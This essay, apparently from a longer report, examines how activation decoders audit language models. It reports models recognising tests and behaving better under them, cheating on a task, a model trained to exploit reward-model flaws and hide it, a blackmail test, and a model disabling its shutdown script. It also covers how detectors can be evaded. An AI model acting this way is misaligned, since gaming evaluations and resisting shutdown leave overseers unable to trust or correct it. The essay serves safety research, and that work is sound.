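In one test, the model learns that an engineer called Kyle is going to replace it and is having an affair. The researchers see whether the model tries to blackmail him. In one run, Opus 4.6 did not, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test. But the autoencoder's explanations of the model's activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

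Nobody can observe what the model believed, so the researchers could not score the explanations against correct answers. Instead, they made three kinds of change that should affect the model's suspicion that it was being evaluated, and checked whether the readings moved in the expected direction. For each transcript, they ran the autoencoder on 50 random tokens from the model's responses. They counted the transcript as showing awareness if a grading model found a reference to an evaluation in any of the 50 explanations. Two researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and found 97% agreement with the grading model.

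| Manipulation | What the researchers did | What happened to the readings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tests and real use | Compared 16 evaluations with transcripts of real use | Above 5% on 10 of the 16 evaluations, and low in real use |
| Steering | Added or subtracted a direction for "this is a test" on six evaluations | Rose with addition and fell with subtraction on all six |
| Realism | Had Claude rewrite the user prompts of 11 evaluations to resemble real requests | Equal or lower on all 11, though several differences were within the noise |

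According to Anthropic, the readings showed test awareness on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in 16% of runs of a test for destructive actions while coding. The figure was below 1% in ordinary conversations on Claude's website. On seven of the 10 evaluations with readings above 5%, the model never mentioned in its output that it might be in a test.

The 5% threshold came from 50 transcripts of Anthropic's staff using Claude for coding. The method flagged two of these, or 4%, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The researchers took 4% as an approximate noise floor. With 50 transcripts, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.5% to 14%, so a reading of 6% is not clearly above the noise, but 26% probably is.

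Some of the three manipulations are more convincing than others. Tests and real conversations contain different text, and the grading model counted an explanation as aware if it mentioned the "swebench task format", which anyone who read the text might recognise. So this comparison shows that the tool can distinguish tests from real use, but it doesn't show whether Opus 4.6 had concluded that it was in a test.

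In the steering experiment, the researchers calculated the direction by comparing a prompt that told the model it was being tested with a similar prompt that didn't. Adding this direction puts information about testing into the activations that the autoencoder reads, so a rise in the readings may show only that the autoencoder can read what the researchers added. The fall in the readings after subtracting the direction is better evidence, because it suggests that the original readings depended on similar information.

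The realism edits kept the task the same, which removes one difference between tests and real use, but they also changed the text. Together, the results make it likely that the readings at least roughly track the model's awareness.

The blackmail test shows how the measure can fail. It was the only evaluation where the model mentioned its suspicion that it was being tested in more than 5% of transcripts, yet the readings showed this awareness less often than the model stated it. One reason is that the readings covered only 50 tokens of a response several thousand tokens long. But even the explanations for tokens next to the model's open statements didn't mention a test, so reading more tokens might not have solved the problem.

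A hit rate that varies between tests also makes comparisons between them unreliable, so comparing two versions of the same test is safer. If the model recognises two different tests equally often, in 40% of runs, but the hit rate is 50% on one and 10% on the other, the readings will be 20% and 4% even without false alarms.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say they have no evidence that the measure is calibrated. A reading of 20% does not mean that the model believes it is in an evaluation 20% of the time. They also call it arbitrary to flag a transcript on the basis of any one of 50 tokens. If all transcripts were alike and all tokens independent, reading 100 tokens instead of 50 would raise a reading from 16% to 29% even if the model stayed the same.

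They considered asking the model afterwards whether the transcript came from an evaluation. They prefer the autoencoder because the model might work out the answer only when asked, or might answer dishonestly.

#### System cards in late 2026

Anthropic has since used internal readings to make a stronger claim. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which reports the model's capabilities and safety tests, gives the share of audit transcripts in which the model seems to have recognised a test and let this influence a meaningful choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the method. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the readings connect the awareness to something the model did.

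Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. Unlike the audit of Opus 4.6, this measure includes the causal claim that awareness shaped the model's choice. If the investigator only reads the activations without changing them, the evidence for that claim is correlational.

cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how awareness changes the model's behaviour, in either direction or size. In some of those transcripts, the model may have been on its best behaviour. In others, awareness may have changed only a harmless detail.

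Researchers can measure the effect without a decoder. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2, a close relative of Mythos 5.2, on a task that tempts models to cheat. When the prompt began by saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. For the earlier Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57% to 53%. These figures give a direction and size for the effect on one artificial task, though peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

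Suppose a model cheats on 7% of the tests it recognises and 34% of the others. If it recognises 43% of its tests, it will cheat on 22% of them overall, and a developer who relies on that figure will underestimate how often the model cheats when it doesn't recognise a test. A system card would be more informative if it reported both how often the model recognises tests and how much its cheating rate changes when it does.

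Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 assesses the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. This is compatible with the 36% figure, because a model can recognise tests and still behave the same way outside them. But to judge how far the audits support that assessment, readers need an estimate of how much recognising a test changes the model's behaviour.

*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* criticises an earlier card for underestimating evaluation awareness. It adds that the evaluator models came largely from the same family as the model they evaluated, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. It concludes that some of the card's verdicts are more confident than the methods justify, not that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

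### Diagnosing a behaviour

A decoder may be a valuable source of hypotheses about why a behaviour occurs, even if many are wrong, as long as the team can check them in another way. During training, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, Arabic or another language. The language appeared in the autoencoder's explanations well before the model wrote any of it. In one case, references to Russian appeared before the user mentioned vodka, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

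Fraser-Taliente and colleagues counted references to languages in five such transcripts, each with a different language. References to the other foreign languages stayed near zero, so the tool wasn't mentioning languages at random. The model's processing seemed to focus heavily on the idea that the user was not a native English speaker. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a response left in the original language, and they later found such examples in the training data.

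Finding the faulty examples strongly supports the diagnosis, because the researchers could have searched the data and found none. The autoencoder could have been wrong about many details without affecting this result. To find out how much of the behaviour the faulty examples caused, someone would have to retrain the model without them.

In another case, the researchers gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the disagreement, which might suggest deception. The explanations did refer to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. They also suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool. The researchers therefore concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive anyone. They checked this account with attribution graphs,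 which estimate how much internal features contribute to an output. In the graphs, the model's earlier answer influenced the output more than the tool's result did.

#### Searching for a hidden motive

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether an AI agent could use an autoencoder to find a hidden motive. The target was the version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned about the biases in the fictitious Oxford study. These were supposed flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. Researchers had trained the target to exploit 47 of them, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to conceal this. To succeed, the agent had to discover that the target was knowingly exploiting these flaws.

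According to Anthropic, agents that had an autoencoder but no access to the target's training data won 12% to 15% of the time. Agents without an autoencoder won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. The autoencoder helped agents connect the odd behaviours to the motive, but it did not help them find significantly more of those behaviours.

Two choices may have made the autoencoder look better than it would in a real audit. The researchers trained it at a layer where earlier work had already found a feature for reward model bias. Autoencoders from a later layer produced no mention of reward models, and an auditor with an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose. The researchers also changed an older set of grading rules to give more credit for evidence from the model's internals. The change was justified because the old rules undervalued such evidence,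 but it favours tools that provide it.

A 13% success rate is more useful if the team can repeat the audit. Ten independent attempts would have a 75% chance of finding the motive at least once. The team would still have to recognise the right report among the ten and know how often agents report a hidden motive in a model that has none.

### Claiming that a trait is absent

An audit that finds nothing is much weaker evidence. Suppose that the team initially thinks there is a 10% chance that its chatbot has a hidden motive. If an audit would find the motive 13% of the time and never gives a false alarm, one unsuccessful audit reduces the probability only to

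(0.10 × 0.87) / (0.10 × 0.87 + 0.90) = 8.8%

To show that a trait is absent, the team needs a detector that would almost certainly have found it. It can estimate the detector's miss rate by testing it on cases where the trait is present. If the miss rate is m, the chance of no misses in n independent cases is (1 − m)ⁿ. The largest miss rate that is still compatible with such a result, at 95% confidence, satisfies

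(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05, so m ≈ 3/n

If a team finds no misses in 300 cases, it can conclude only that the miss rate is below about 1%. To show that the rate is below one in a million, it would need about 3 million correctly labelled cases without a miss. For strategic deception, Smith and colleagues doubt that researchers have even a modest number of suitable examples.

The cases also have to be independent. If the 300 cases are 30 rewordings of each of 10 jailbreaks, the detector may treat all the rewordings of a jailbreak alike. The team then has closer to 10 independent cases than 300, and with 10 it can show only that the miss rate is below 26%.

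Even a correct bound on the average miss rate offers little protection against people who choose their own cases. At a miss rate of 1%, someone who tries 100 independent disguises has a 63% chance of getting at least one past the detector. They can then reuse any disguise that works and share it with others.

Behavioural tests have a similar problem if the model recognises them. Nanda and colleagues (2025) recount in *A pragmatic vision for interpretability* that Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests. The model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. When Anthropic researchers subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness from its activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

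The steering showed that the 0% was misleading, which probably matters more than the exact new figure. The 8% would be a good estimate of behaviour outside tests only if the steering removed all of the model's awareness of being tested and changed nothing else. Nanda and colleagues say it only partly mitigated the problem. An internal intervention can therefore show that it is unsafe to claim a behaviour is absent, without being precise enough to establish how often it occurs.

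### Forecasting behaviour after a change

A company may want to use a decoder to predict how its chatbot will behave after more training. The decoder's accuracy on the current chatbot is weak evidence that it can do this, because training can change how activations relate to behaviour. Predicting the effects of patching is a more relevant test for an explainer, but a patch alters one run of the model, whereas training alters its weights.

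The most direct evidence would come from forecasts that the team recorded before earlier changes and then compared with the results. For example, the diagnosis of language switching implies that a model trained without the faulty examples will switch languages less often. If it did, the team would have more reason to trust forecasts about similar corrections to the training data.

For forecasts of how a model will behave after a change, the number of changes tested matters more than the number of requests. A team that retrains its chatbot once and tests it on 10,000 requests learns a lot about that version, but it has tested its forecasting method only once. Even after 20 correct forecasts in a row, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is 14%, and that limit applies only if the next change resembles the previous 20.

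The team can usually test the new chatbot directly after each change, so they may not need a forecast. Forecasts matter most when testing is expensive or dangerous, or when the model might detect that it is being tested.

### The debate over proxy tasks

These uses bear on a wider disagreement about how researchers should judge interpretability. Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind have given up the goal of completely reverse-engineering neural networks. They now favour judging methods by proxy tasks, measurable tasks that stand in for the real goal. They recommend choosing a different task if success on the current one wouldn't make them believe they had made progress towards that goal.

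They came to this view partly through their own work on sparse autoencoders. For much of 2024, they judged the autoencoders by how accurately these rebuilt activations from a small number of concepts. The scores improved, but it was unclear what a given error meant for anyone using the tool. They learned more from practical tests. For example, they had expected classifiers built from interpretable concepts to generalise better to new kinds of data, but this mostly proved false.

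Nanda and colleagues also recommend trying simple methods before complicated ones. In one of their studies, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of mathematics problems. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, which suggested it was confused about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. They found and tested this explanation without examining the model's activations.

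A proxy task need not be narrow. One of their examples is the search for Haiku's hidden motive, and they would also accept any prediction that follows from an explanation and could turn out false. By this standard, predicting that the training data contains faulty examples is a better test than predicting the next words of a web page.

Joshi and colleagues also apply their objection to practical tests, arguing that success on a proxy means little if a method could solve it and still fail at the real goal. They cite classifiers built from sparse autoencoders, which failed on new kinds of data. They think this was predictable because the training data did not determine which concepts would carry over. They accept that knowing a method works may be enough for exploration, but argue that before a safety-critical deployment, people have to ask why it works and when it will stop working.

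The two sides disagree less than this suggests. Nanda and colleagues warn that optimising too hard for a proxy defeats its purpose. Their example is a lie detector that catches only open admissions such as "I should lie now". It would do very well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception. Joshi and colleagues would say the benchmark doesn't rule out the wrong explanation of the detector's success. Both would want to test the detector on lies that contain no admission.

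The two groups differ more about what to do when nobody knows which test to add. Joshi and colleagues want researchers to state the assumptions under which a method must find the right concepts, so that others can check them. This makes failures easier to anticipate, but some of the assumptions, such as that concepts are encoded linearly, are hard to verify in a large language model. Nanda and colleagues would keep trying new proxies and looking for ways they could mislead. This finds many problems, but it can't show that none remain.

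Steinhardt takes a position between aiming for complete understanding and judging tools only by practical results. He proposes training specialised assistants on tasks, such as predicting the results of interventions, that they could do well only by learning something important about a network's internal structure. A bottleneck or some other feature would make what they learned accessible to people. Researchers could then measure progress by how well the assistants predict, while still aiming for understanding.

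Much depends on whether a task requires that knowledge. The web text used to train the Predictive Concept Decoder mostly doesn't require it, while the patching results that Li and colleagues used come closer. Steinhardt's proposal is therefore most convincing for assistants that learn from interventions and are tested on new kinds of intervention.

The proxy approach seems right for an alarm or a comparison, because the team can often build a test that closely resembles the intended use. For claims about absence or future versions of a model, the test usually lacks the cases that matter most, so the team has to rely on assumptions of the kind Joshi and colleagues want it to state.

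### Decoders in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A decoder can support one step without supporting the whole argument. To see how much the decoder contributes, the team has to follow a dangerous case from beginning to end.

Suppose the chatbot would give dangerous help in 100 of every million conversations. The alarm catches 99 of them and holds the replies for review. But only about 1% of alarms are real, and the reviewers, who see false alarms all day, dismiss 10% of the real ones.

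| Version of the system | Missed by the alarm | Dismissed by reviewers | Dangerous replies per million conversations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As described | 1 | 9.9 | 10.9 |
| With an alarm that misses nothing | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| With half as many reviewer errors | 1 | 5 | 6 |

Here, raising the hit rate from 99% to 100% would prevent only about one more dangerous reply per million conversations. Reducing false alarms might prevent more, if it helped reviewers pay attention. The safety case would also have to show that the alarm sounds before the reply reaches the user, and that the 99% hit rate holds for the people trying hardest to evade the alarm.

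Some safety questions are about what would have happened otherwise. Joshi and colleagues give the example of whether an output would have been harmful if nobody had intervened. For a chatbot, one can answer this by running the held requests in isolation, but this is harder for an agent whose next step depends on how real people and websites respond.

A decoder can also test an assumption behind other evidence. A safety case based on the chatbot's good behaviour in tests depends on the chatbot behaving similarly when it doesn't suspect a test. High readings of evaluation awareness give the team a reason to doubt this and to measure how the awareness affects behaviour. Low readings are less informative, because in the blackmail test the autoencoder missed awareness that Opus 4.6 had expressed in its own words.
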